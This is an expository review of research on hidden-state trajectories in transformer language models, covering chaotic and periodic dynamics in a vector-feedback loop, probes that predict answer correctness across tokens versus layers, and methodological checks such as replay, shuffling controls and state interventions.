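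At a high enough temperature, the factor 1/T shrinks all differences, and Jones proves that the loop then converges to a single fixed point from every start. The proof guarantees this only for temperatures in the thousands, while the highest temperature at which the long unsteered tests showed chaos was about 1.9. At temperatures near zero, one token usually gets almost all the probability, and the loop approaches greedy decoding with a memory of one token, which must eventually repeat. Jones found both cycles and chaos between these extremes.

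These cycles require the computation in the transformer's layers. Qwen2.5-0.5B uses the same matrix to look up tokens and to score them. If such a model skipped its layers and passed its input vector straight to the unembedding, a quantity similar to energy would fall at every step until the state stopped moving. The state could then never return to an earlier one after leaving it, so cycles of two or more steps would be impossible.

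### Cycles and chaos in the feedback loop

Jones proved that the loop has two attracting cycles at one steering strength and a temperature of about 0.71, using computer arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds. In one cycle, the most probable tokens alternate between "is" and "it", and in the other they are a blank line, "The" and "existence". The starting vector determines which text the model repeats. The proof guarantees only a tiny basin around each cycle, but simulations at a nearby setting also reached both.

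As Jones changed the steering strength, the three-step cycle turned into a six-step one. The most probable tokens stayed the same, but their probabilities alternated between two sets of values. The period kept doubling, and Jones located nine doublings in all, the last from a period of 768 steps. The intervals in steering strength between successive doublings shrank by a factor that reached 4.6688. In theory, this factor approaches Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.6692, in a large class of systems, including simple one-variable rules. Near this cycle, the loop therefore seems to behave much like a one-variable system, although its state has 896 variables.

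Beyond the period doublings, the loop became chaotic. In a detailed map of temperatures and steering strengths, 30% of the settings had a positive Lyapunov exponent and did not repeat with any period up to 32. Some of this chaos was temporary. When Jones continued 384 apparently chaotic runs from two such maps for 100,000 steps, 65 settled into cycles, the slowest after 97,500 steps. A few dozen layers would be far too few to distinguish temporary chaos from chaos that lasts.

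A path can also linger where an attractor used to be. At a certain steering strength, the "is it" cycle merges with an unstable cycle and both disappear, but states near their former location still change very little in each round. Just past this threshold, a path took 144 rounds to leave the area. The delay grows roughly as one over the square root of the distance from the threshold, so it doubles when that distance falls to a quarter. Jones predicted such delays from the model's derivatives before measuring them, and 42 of 48 predictions were correct to within one round. Jones also cites similar delays in a small looped transformer. Slow movement near one point over a few dozen layers therefore doesn't prove that there is a fixed point.

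Repeating text also doesn't prove that the state repeats. In one run, the most probable tokens followed the same seven-token pattern for 2,000 steps while the vectors moved chaotically. At one place in the pattern, the probability of a double line break varied between 0.235 and 0.254 without repeating.

These results appear in several models and with different steering vectors. Changing only the temperature produced chaos in 11 of 14 models, and steering produced it in Llama-3.3-70B. In the main model, three random steering vectors led to slightly more chaos than one that Jones built from philosophical sentences, so the vector's meaning doesn't seem to cause the chaos.

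Rounding errors can also grow exponentially in this loop, which can't happen in a standard transformer while two runs have the same tokens. Jones ran the same loops twice, changing only how the processor grouped them into batches. The two runs separated in 190 of 192 chaotic loops, at roughly the time expected from the Lyapunov exponent, and stayed together in 182 of 192 periodic ones.

Feeding back vectors made less difference in a test with a growing context. When three reasoning models solved maths problems with Soft Thinking, changing the batch layout altered 14.5% to 28.9% of their answers, compared with 10.2% to 21.5% for ordinary sampled reasoning. Nearly all of the changes occurred on problems where a model reached its token limit. Jones regards generation with a growing context as a different system from the fixed loop, so the cycles and chaos in that loop are not evidence that ordinary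 text generation behaves the same way.

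## Which direction carries information about whether an answer is right?

Several research groups have used hidden-state trajectories to predict whether a model's answer is right. When a model writes out long reasoning, simple measures across the tokens have so far predicted correctness better than simple measures through the layers. The length of the reasoning and the difficulty of the question may explain part of the difference, since both can make a mistake more likely whatever path the hidden states take.

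Most of these studies report an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a value well below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher scores than right ones.

### Three measures across a reasoning trace

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, studied reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working, called a trace, before they answer. They cut each trace into N segments of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states within each segment. If x(n) is the average state of segment n at one layer, their three measures are:

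    net change        = |x(N) − x(1)| / N
    cumulative change = |x(2) − x(1)| + ... + |x(N) − x(N−1)|
    aligned change    = average cosine between each step x(n) − x(n−1)
                        and the whole displacement x(N) − x(1)

They computed each measure at every layer and averaged the results. For the earlier path of 3 units east and then 4 units north, N is 3, the net change is 5/3 = 1.67 and the cumulative change is 7. The two steps have cosines of 0.6 and 0.8 with the whole displacement, so the aligned change is 0.7.

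The team tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-14B on 198 graduate-level science questions, 30 competition maths problems and 180 route-planning problems. Each model produced five traces per problem. The table gives the average AUC over the nine combinations of model and dataset, with cumulative change reversed so that a higher score predicts a right answer.

| Measure | Taken from | Average AUC | Lowest and highest |
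|---|---|---|---|
| Net change | Tokens | 0.71 | 0.63–0.92 |
| Cumulative change | Tokens | 0.74 | 0.66–0.95 |
| Aligned change | Tokens | 0.73 | 0.64–0.91 |
| Layer magnitude | Layers | 0.58 | 0.30–0.80 |
| Layer angle | Layers | 0.67 | 0.39–0.88 |
| Logit margin | Output | 0.59 | 0.44–0.73 |
| Entropy | Output | 0.44 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Perplexity | Output | 0.49 | 0.27–0.66 |

Right answers tended to come with a larger net change, a smaller cumulative change and a larger aligned change. Vilas and colleagues conclude that hidden states move further and more directly when reasoning succeeds than when it fails.

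The three output measures describe the model's confidence in the first token of its final answer. Entropy looks worse in the table than it is, because a confident model has low entropy and the table doesn't reverse the score. Its average would be 0.56 if reversed, still well below the token measures.

Some of the detailed results appear to contain copying errors. For Phi-4, net and aligned change have identical AUCs and identical correlations with accuracy on two of the three datasets, which is unlikely for two different measures. Cumulative change, the best of the three measures on average, doesn't have this problem.

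### Which layer measures did they use?

The two layer measures come from Chain-of-Embedding, a method that Yiming Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024. It judges an answer by how far the hidden state moves and turns on its way through the layers. Vilas and colleagues used these versions:

    layer magnitude = (1/L) · path length / chord
    layer angle     = (1/L) · sum of angles between neighbouring layers' states
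                      / angle between the first and last layers' states

Layer magnitude is the length-to-chord ratio divided by the number of layers. The angles are between the states themselves, whereas a turning angle is between successive steps.

Neither measure was consistent. On the same 30 maths problems, layer magnitude had an AUC of 0.80 for DeepSeek and 0.30 for Qwen3, so longer paths went with right answers in DeepSeek and wrong answers in Qwen3. Layer angle did better than layer magnitude. Cumulative change beat layer angle in eight of the nine combinations, but by less than 0.07 in five of those eight.

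The comparison also puts the layers at a disadvantage, because Vilas and colleagues averaged the hidden states over 500 tokens before measuring the path through the layers. If the token-specific parts of what each layer adds were independent across tokens, this averaging would shrink them by a factor of about 22. The study then compares token measures with only two numbers that summarize the averaged path, so it does not show how much information the full layer paths of individual tokens contain.

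### Could length explain the result?

All three token measures depend on the length of the trace, even for a path without any structure. In the null model for tokens, the states are independent, so the distance from the first state to the last doesn't grow with the number of segments. Vilas and colleagues divided this distance by N to control for length, which makes net change smaller for longer traces. Cumulative change grows with every extra step.

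Aligned change falls with length too. The steps add up to the whole displacement, so if all the steps are equally long, the average cosine works out as

    aligned change = chord / path length

This is the inverse of the length-to-chord ratio. With independent states, and with typical steps and chords of length 1, the three measures come out roughly as follows:

| | 10 segments (5,000 tokens) | 30 segments (15,000 tokens) |
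|---|---|---|
| Net change | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Cumulative change | 9 | 29 |
| Aligned change | 0.11 | 0.03 |

If wrong answers had longer traces, that alone would give them a smaller net change, a larger cumulative change and a smaller aligned change, even if their reasoning moved as directly as that of right answers. Vilas and colleagues found this same pattern. Trace length can't affect the layer measures in this way, because every trace passes through the same number of layers.

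Vilas and colleagues do not report an AUC for length alone. They tested picking the shortest of five answers, which was 1.4% less accurate on average than a majority vote. But that test compares answers to the same question, so length could still predict mistakes across questions, because harder questions tend to need longer reasoning.

Their test on unfinished traces is a better check. When they computed net and cumulative change from only the first 4,000 tokens, AUCs were already above 0.6. Except for traces that had ended by then, these partial traces were all the same length, so length probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

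### Early and late steps

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tested length directly. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, starting each step with the word "Step". They recorded the hidden state just before each "Step" and just before the marker that introduces the final answer.

Right and wrong solutions moved almost the same distance at first. In the final layer, the distance between the states before steps 1 and 2 averaged 170.1 for right solutions and 169.8 for wrong ones. The last movement was larger for right solutions, at 115.0 compared with 101.6 for wrong ones.

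A linear classifier trained on the late states had an average AUC of 0.83 across layers, compared with 0.63 for one trained on the movement from step 1 to step 2. In a separate comparison using the best layer for each method, the late trajectory scored 0.852, information from a logit lens scored 0.765, and the number of steps alone scored 0.649. When Sun and colleagues balanced the lengths of right and wrong solutions, the trajectory score fell only to 0.847. Length, at least when measured in steps, therefore explains little of this result.

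Most of the information was in a single state. The classifier used the state before the answer marker and the last movement towards it. The state alone gave an average AUC of 0.81, and adding the movement raised it by only about 0.02.

The classifier's performance also depended on the task and the format. Trained on GSM8K, it scored 0.87 there, 0.73 on harder maths problems and 0.64 on an exam covering many subjects. Its GSM8K score fell to 0.60 when the model could choose its own format.

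### Both directions on the same answers

A fairer comparison uses the same answers for both directions. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) compares Chain-of-Embedding with its own token-axis method on 86 maths questions, half from the easiest level of a benchmark and half from the hardest. The answers came from the 0.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

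Their method uses one layer, three quarters of the way up the network. It reduces each hidden state to 15 numbers and describes the path across the tokens by its average position, spread, first and last states, average velocity and speed. A trained linear classifier turns these into a score. Chain-of-Embedding uses all the layers and a fixed formula, which has two versions, CoE-R and CoE-C.

| AUC | 0.5B, first 20% of answer | 0.5B, full answer | 7B, first 20% of answer | 7B, full answer |
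|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-axis method | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| CoE-C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| CoE-R | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

The full answers are the fairer test, because Chain-of-Embedding works on completed answers. The token-axis method still performs clearly better on them, but this result compares a trained classifier of token states with an untrained formula for layer movement. Of the 77 numbers the classifier uses, only two describe the lengths of the steps. Most of the others describe where the states are, and the average velocity is just the difference between the last state and the first, divided by the number of steps. Training the same classifier on the layer path would separate the effect of direction from that of training.

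The mix of easy and hard questions raises another problem. The 7B model gave right answers 96% of the time on easy questions and 48% on hard ones. About 67% of its right answers were to easy questions, and 93% of its wrong answers were to hard ones. Suppose a score marked only whether a question was easy or hard:

    right answer easy, wrong answer hard:   0.67 · 0.93 = 0.62
    both easy or both hard (a tie):         0.36, which counts half = 0.18
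    AUC = 0.62 + 0.18 = 0.80

So difficulty alone would score 0.80, higher than Chain-of-Embedding. The same calculation gives 0.78 for the 0.5B model and 0.84 for a 1.5B version. The token-axis method scored 0.85 on the 1.5B version, so the path may have added almost no information there beyond the question's difficulty.

Masoomi and colleagues also show that the path does indicate how hard a question is. They counted the directions needed to account for most of the variation in the hidden states during an answer, and this count separated easy questions from hard ones with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.96.

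### Holding the question fixed

Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each, getting nine right on the first and one on the second. If every answer to the first question gets the same high score and every answer to the second gets the same low score, the score's AUC is 0.90 when all the answers are pooled. Within each question, its AUC is 0.5, because right and wrong answers get the same score.

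He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, sampling 32 answers per question from four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They used a linear classifier to predict whether each answer would be correct from final-layer states about 15% of the way through it. They measured the classifier's AUC both across questions and within each question that had both right and wrong answers.

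| Dataset | Across questions | Within questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.72 | 0.52 |

These are averages over the four models. For one model on GSM8K, the classifier's score barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62, but in most cases it fell close to chance because much of the classifier's apparent performance had come from the question.

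Another test supports this. He and colleagues cut off two models' answers at different points and forced the models to answer immediately. Almost none of the answers forced near the start were right, although a classifier could already predict whether the full answer would be. The early states evidently contained information about the chances of success before the model could produce the solution.

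Despite the fall, early states may still contain information about the quality of a particular answer. A classifier trained across questions may rely on question difficulty because that is the easiest way to predict the label. When He and colleagues trained a classifier on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, at matching stages of the reasoning, its within-question AUC at the last stage ranged from 0.61 to 0.94. Late states therefore contain information that can be used to tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

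This is consistent with the contrast Sun and colleagues found between early and late steps. Their early AUC of 0.63 is low enough to come from difficulty alone. Their late AUC probably reflects the solution as well. However, they used greedy decoding, which gives one answer per question, so they could not compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

Vilas and colleagues have indirect evidence that the token path carries information about which answers to the same question are right. After 2,000 tokens of five parallel traces, a classifier used their measures to choose one trace to finish. This method used 61% fewer tokens than a majority vote of all five traces. It was also more accurate in seven of the nine combinations, and by 2.1% on average over all nine. Because the five traces answer the same question, its difficulty can't help the classifier choose between them. The accuracy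 gains are small, though. On the 30 maths problems, one more right answer would raise accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

### What do the layers reveal when the question is fixed?

Some studies of the layers hold the question constant in another way. They pair each question with several possible answers and record one forward pass per pair. Every question then comes with both right and wrong answers, so the question's difficulty can't distinguish them.

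In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) first tried fixed formulas on the layer path, such as the length of each step, changes in that length, curvature and total path length. Step length worked best in Llama 3.1 8B, where it sometimes beat the model's own choice of answer. But no formula worked consistently across benchmarks, and the results for Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent.

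They then trained an LSTM, a small recurrent network, on the full steps, which include direction as well as length. The LSTM reads all the layers for the first token, then all the layers for the second, and so on. Whichever of the eight benchmarks it was trained on, the LSTM was better on average at judging answers from other benchmarks than a linear classifier that used the middle layer. However, the LSTM reached only 53% after training on yes/no questions.

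Damirchi and colleagues also trained the LSTM on only one row or one column of the grid. The table shows the LSTM's average accuracy on the benchmarks left out of its training.

| Input | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, all tokens | 70.4% | 70.8% |
| Last token, all layers | 73.7% | 76.1% |
| All tokens, all layers | 79.3% | 76.3% |

(ARC is a set of school science questions with a harder and an easier part.)

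Here the column did better than the row, the opposite of the result for long reasoning traces. But the row in this test contains what one layer adds at each token, not the differences between successive tokens. The last token can also draw on all the earlier ones through attention, so its column reflects the whole answer. The states can also change much less across a supplied answer of a few words than across thousands of tokens of reasoning.

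Using steps instead of hidden states made less difference than the method's rationale suggests. On unfamiliar benchmarks, an LSTM given the hidden states did better than the step-based method after training on ARC-Challenge, scoring 83.6%, and about equally well after training on ARC-Easy. Using steps had a clear advantage only with a third training set, where it gave a score of 76.8%, compared with 69.9% for states.

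*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that the steps between hidden states leave out part of the signal. A move from 2 to 3 is the same step as a move from 7 to 8, but the two may mean different things. In its test on ARC-Challenge, a linear classifier given a single middle-layer state was right 68.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for an LSTM given only the steps.

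A full set of steps omits only the starting vector, but the LSTM would have to learn to add up the steps to track the state.

Putting the states back has a drawback, because they also contain information about an answer's wording. A classifier can learn which words tend to occur in right answers on one benchmark, which may not help on another. The proposed compromise combines the steps with two limited views of the state. One gives only the nearest of a set of learned reference points, and the other gives the state's direction, but not its length, at six middle-to-late layers. According to the paper, this improved the choice of answers on unfamiliar reasoning benchmarks by up to 12% over the steps alone and up to 21% over a single-layer classifier.

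The layers therefore carry information about correctness even when the question is fixed. However, the researchers supplied the answers in these tests, and the full LSTM reads across tokens as well as layers. None of these six papers reports a within-question AUC for a layer-only measure of a model's own reasoning. We don't know whether Chain-of-Embedding's scores would also fall in such a test.

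### Does a predictive path follow a law of motion?

A path can predict whether an answer is right even if it doesn't follow a rule that leads from each state to the next. For example, the number of reasoning steps predicts mistakes to some extent but doesn't determine the next hidden state.

Damirchi and colleagues found that the order of the steps mattered. After training on ARC-Challenge, the LSTM reached 79.3% on unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 73.2% for a network that processed each step separately and averaged the results. But the averaging network also had no labels showing which layer or token each step came from. The same addition can have a different effect at layer 5 than at layer 30, so the missing labels could explain its lower score. Giving the averaging network those labels would test this.

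Changing the states while the model generates text provides limited causal evidence. Sun and colleagues calculated the average path of correct solutions and pushed the model's state back towards it whenever the state strayed too far. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on six-step problems and hardly changed on problems with five or fewer steps. The intervention, rather than the model's own update rule, moves the state back, so the average path is not an attractor in this experiment.

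He and colleagues added a vector pointing from unsuccessful towards successful states, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.3% to 84.6%. They added it at the final layer, so it could influence later reasoning only through the choice of tokens.

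## How can a reader tell which direction a claim is about?

Readers often can't tell from a study's summary whether a claim is about a path through the layers or a path across the tokens. For example, He and colleagues report "straighter hidden-state trajectories at sentence endings", which could describe either path, and only their methods show that they measured both. The subscripts in the formulas are usually a better guide than words such as "time" or "evolution", though in two published cases a subscript changes its meaning or disappears.

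### One letter for layers and tokens

Zhang and Dong (2025), in *Dynamic Manifold Evolution Theory*, describe text generation as the motion of a hidden state over a landscape:

    dh/dt = −∇V(h) + g(h, u)

V is an energy that stands for the coherence of the meaning, and the first term moves the state downhill. The second term, g, is a push from the context u. Euler's method turns the equation into steps:

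    h(t+1) = h(t) + Δt · [ −∇V(h(t)) + g(h(t), u(t)) ]

In the table that maps this equation onto a transformer, t is the layer number, the MLP supplies the downhill term, and attention supplies the push. But in the predictions about text, t is the token number. For example, one proposition links the distance between h(t−1) and h(t) to the difference between the model's predictions for successive tokens.

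The measurements also follow the states across tokens. Zhang and Dong had DeepSeek-R1 continue "The future of AI is" for 100 tokens, ten times at each of 40 sampling settings. They recorded every layer, but their three measures have no layer index. C is the average distance between successive token states, Q measures how clearly the states form clusters, and P measures how persistent the loops in the cloud of states are. None of them tests the path through the layers that the equation is supposed to describe.

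Zhang and Dong acknowledge that the mapping is approximate and that their correlations don't establish causes. They bound the error between the continuous path and its discrete version, but this compares two versions of one path, so it can't connect layers to tokens. A better defence might be that u can include the whole context, which would let the equation hold across tokens even though one token's state doesn't determine the next. Their stability theorem would then require the context's effect on the state to meet a condition that their experiments don't test.

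C is large when the states jump far, yet the proposition treats a high C as a sign of smoothness. In the regression, a higher C went with lower perplexity, meaning the text was less surprising to another model. Zhang and Dong conclude that smoother paths produce more fluent text, but by their own formula the result implies that longer jumps do, unless they reversed the sign of C before fitting.

Fluent text doesn't require similar predictions at successive tokens. After "The ferry leaves at", a model should predict a time, and after "noon", something else. If a text only repeats "noon", the model's predictions could be almost identical at every token.

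### The path of an average

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, traced 150 prompts of 5 to 15 tokens through GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all n tokens:

    average(l) = [ h(1, l) + h(2, l) + ... + h(n, l) ] / n

They chose the average to reduce the influence of position and to compare prompts of different lengths. Averaging makes the path more stable, because independent differences between tokens shrink by a factor of √n, which is 3 for nine tokens. Averages can also represent a text's content well. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that an average over generated tokens did this better than any single token's state.

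The shape of the path is a different matter. Here are two tokens with hidden states of two numbers each:

| Layer | Token A | Token B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 4) | (0, 2) |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, 2) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 4) | (2, 2) |

Both tokens turn by 90° at layer 1, but their average moves in a straight line because the turns cancel. The average can also turn when neither token does. If token A moves 1 unit east and then 3 more, while token B moves 3 units north and then 1 more, their average turns by 53°.

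Averaging can also make curvature depend on the length of the prompt. Suppose each token's step has a shared part of length 1, which always points the same way, and a part of length 2 in a random direction that differs between tokens and layers. The cosine between successive steps of the average is then about

    cosine = 1 / (1 + 4/n)

A single token turns by 78°, an average of 5 tokens by 56°, and an average of 15 tokens by 38°. The longer prompt has a straighter path even though the individual tokens behave the same way.

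Pandey and colleagues found average turns of 41° to 48° for reasoning prompts and 15° to 18° for small variations in wording. They suggest that curvature reflects the complexity of the task. If the reasoning prompts were longer, the length effect would have narrowed this gap. But the tokens in reasoning prompts may have less movement in common, which would make the average path bend more even if no token turned more sharply. Measuring each token's path would distinguish between these explanations.

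Pandey and colleagues say such an analysis could show effects that the average hides but would need too much memory for paragraph-length texts. Their own prompts are short enough that storing every token's state for all 150 of them in the Qwen model would take at most about 400 megabytes, at four bytes per number.

The average is also not a complete state, because two sets of tokens with the same average can have different averages after the next layer. Suppose a layer adds to each number its square. Tokens at 1 and −1 average 0, and the layer moves them to 2 and 0, which average 1. Two tokens at 0 also average 0, but the layer leaves them at 0.

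A reliable average can still hide the individual paths. Quemy averaged over many contexts with the same next token, then split each token's occurrences into two random halves and compared their averages, which shows how much noise remains. In the table above, a larger sample of tokens like A and B could pass this test perfectly, but the average would still not show the bends.

Some of the numbers from Pandey and colleagues also need confirmation. They report that the states for an ambiguous word in two contexts move apart through the layers, reaching a distance of 0.67 in GPT-2. The caption of the accompanying graph gives the final distance as 0.666 and attributes the ratio of final to initial distance to "mock data".

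### Write out the indices, the state and the rule

A reader can rewrite each measurement in terms of h(t, l) to see which index changes and which stays fixed. This makes it clear when a theory about layers rests on data about tokens, as in Zhang and Dong's case. If the measurement uses an average, the formula should also show what the average covers.

Systems that use tools may need another index. Pakniyat keeps a separate count of switches between writing text and running a tool, in addition to the layer and token indices. When a tool returns its result, the software adds tokens the model didn't choose to the context, so a sudden jump in the token path at that point may have an external cause.

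The reader can next identify the complete state, which is the row of hidden states plus the layer number when moving through the layers, and either the context or the cache plus the newest token when moving across the tokens. A claim that treats a single vector as the complete state may mistake the influence of the context for noise or instability.

It also matters whether the same rule applies at every step. Zhang and Dong use one energy V for every step, but they match it to the MLP, whose weights differ from layer to layer. A separate energy for each layer would be closer to the architecture. The state could then move to lower energy at every layer without approaching any particular point, because the energy function would keep changing.

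Looped transformers do apply the same rule repeatedly. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) plots paths for four of them, with separate plots for token positions near the beginning, middle and end of maths prompts. Each path stays at one token position, so readers can tell that it shows repeated computation rather than the model generating more text.

### Which token does a state belong to?

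In "The ferry leaves at noon", two hidden states have a claim to the word "noon". The model uses the state above "at" to predict "noon", before the software has chosen it. The state above "noon" has read the word and predicts what follows:

    h(4, L) predicts token 5
    h(5, L) has read token 5 and predicts token 6

Papers number these states differently. Anderson calls the state at the last prompt token h₀ and the state at the first generated token h₁, so h₀ predicts the first generated token.

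*Improving Tail-Augmented Speculative Drafting with Hidden State Mixing and Gradient Detach* (2026) trains a small module to predict several tokens ahead. The module takes the main model's state at position t, which is used to predict token t + 1, and adds the vector for token t + 1. The output is still labeled t, although the module's input now includes token t + 1 and its output is used to predict token t + 2.

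The meaning of a result depends on which position the state comes from. Suppose a classifier tells right answers from wrong ones using the state above the answer. If the right answer is 7 and the wrong ones are mostly 8, the classifier may only be detecting which number the model wrote. The state one position earlier is computed before that number is chosen, so it can't contain the outcome, though it can show which answer the model favours. The model chooses "noon" between h(4, L) and h(5, L), so a paper should specify which of the two words it assigns that step to.

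### Replay the finished text

Replaying a text under teacher forcing helps separate the effects of the text from the effects of generating it. Anderson replayed each answer this way to avoid confusion about which states the software returns at each generation step.

A replay may differ numerically from the original run, so the two are worth comparing. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found small but significant differences in token probabilities between vLLM and Transformers, two software packages for running language models.

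Zhang and Dong found that low temperatures produce smooth paths. Replaying a finished text gives the same path at any temperature, so temperature can change the path only by changing what the model writes. Text generated at low temperatures may, for example, be more repetitive.

Another test is to give the model comparable text written by a person or another model. If the same pattern appears, the model doesn't have to generate the text itself for the pattern to occur. If the pattern appears only in the model's own text, the next step is to check whether the two sets of texts differ in wording and predictability.

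### Shuffle tokens or layers

Shuffling the recorded states keeps the points of a path but destroys their order, so a measure that gives the same value afterwards can't describe movement. Zhang and Dong's Q and P both give the same value, because clusters and loops in a cloud of points don't depend on the order of the points. The two clusters Zhang and Dong found are well separated, with a score of 0.76 out of a possible 1. This shows that the states fall into groups, but not that a path stays in a group after entering it, as it would with an attractor.

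A change after shuffling can also be uninformative. Pandey and colleagues defined a convergence index as the average distance between unrelated prompts minus the average distance between related ones. The index rose through the layers, but not after they shuffled the layers. However, they calculated each value within a single layer, so shuffling only reordered the values, as in changing 0, 0.2, 0.4 to 0.4, 0, 0.2. Shuffling would disrupt any steadily rising series in the same way.

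Their other control is more useful. When they assigned prompts to random categories, the index peaked at 0.02 or 0.03 instead of between 0.41 and 0.58, so the categories matter. But the index could still rise while related prompts move apart. If the distance between related prompts grows from 0.5 to 0.7 and the distance between unrelated ones grows from 0.5 to 1.2, the index rises from 0 to 0.5.

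For bends along the layers, shuffling the steps is better than shuffling the states. Shuffling the states creates long jumps, which can lengthen the path. The path 0, 1, 2, 3 has a length of 3, but the same states in the order 2, 0, 3, 1 give a length of 7. Shuffling the steps keeps the start, the end and the total length, and changes only the route between them.

Shuffling the words before the model reads them is another kind of control, because the model then computes different states. Hosseini and colleagues used this control to show that straightening across tokens depends on word order.

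### Change the state and follow the effect

A path that predicts the model's behaviour may not influence it. Pandey and colleagues make this point about their own results and recommend experiments that change the hidden states.

Across tokens, such an experiment should separate the effect of the cache from the effect of the chosen token. In the three-layer ferry example, a researcher could change h(4, 2), the second-layer state above "at", but still force the next token to be "noon". Any difference in later columns must then come through the cache. In another run, the researcher could let the changed state affect the choice of the fifth token but restore the original cache entries at position 4 before continuing, so that any later difference must come through the chosen token.

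Changing the top-layer state would have no effect in the first run, as the grid implies. This test identifies mistaken claims that a top-layer state pulls later states towards it, when the context shapes them all.

### Rewriting a claim about an attractor

Suppose a paper claims that "the model's hidden state settles into an attractor as it reasons." The claim doesn't specify a layer or a token position, and "as it reasons" could mean a single forward pass or a thousand generated tokens. "Attractor" is also usually too strong a term for either path in a standard transformer, because the update rule changes from layer to layer and the context grows with each token.

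If the claim is about the layers, it could become "At most positions in the model's written reasoning, the top prediction stops changing before the last quarter of the layers."

Testing the claim requires a lens and a replay of the reasoning texts. At each position, the researcher finds the settling layer, as Hu did for ordinary continuations. Hu found that tokens settled late in most of the six models, which suggests that the claim could easily be false. A second lens would show whether the result depends on the decoding method. The claim concerns only the prediction, because the vector can keep moving after the top token stops changing. If the claim was meant to say that the layers correct disturbances, the researcher would need to displace the state at several layers and measure how much of the displacement remains.

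If the claim is about the tokens, it could be rewritten as "When the model works on the same problem many times, its states at layer 20 become more alike between runs as the reasoning gets longer, and become more alike again after an inserted error."

A researcher can test this by sampling 50 solutions to each problem and recording the hidden state at the line break that ends each reasoning step. Using the same token each time removes one source of difference between the states. The distance between states from solutions to the same problem should shrink from step to step. It should shrink more than the distance between states from different problems, since all solutions may end with similar phrases. The researcher then inserts a wrong statement into half of the solutions and checks whether their states move back towards those of the other half.

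Similar wording alone could make the states similar. To check for this, the researcher can add the same closing passage to different solutions and replay them through the model. If this brings the states just as close together, the convergence may come from the shared words.

The runs must also continue well past the point where the states seem to settle. Zhang and Dong saw one path approach a particular region between tokens 70 and 100 and interpreted this as the natural closure of the content, but their experiment stopped every text at 100 tokens. If "settles" only means that the text starts to repeat itself, counting repeated tokens would be simpler. Hu reports a token-revisit rate of this kind separately from the settling layer.
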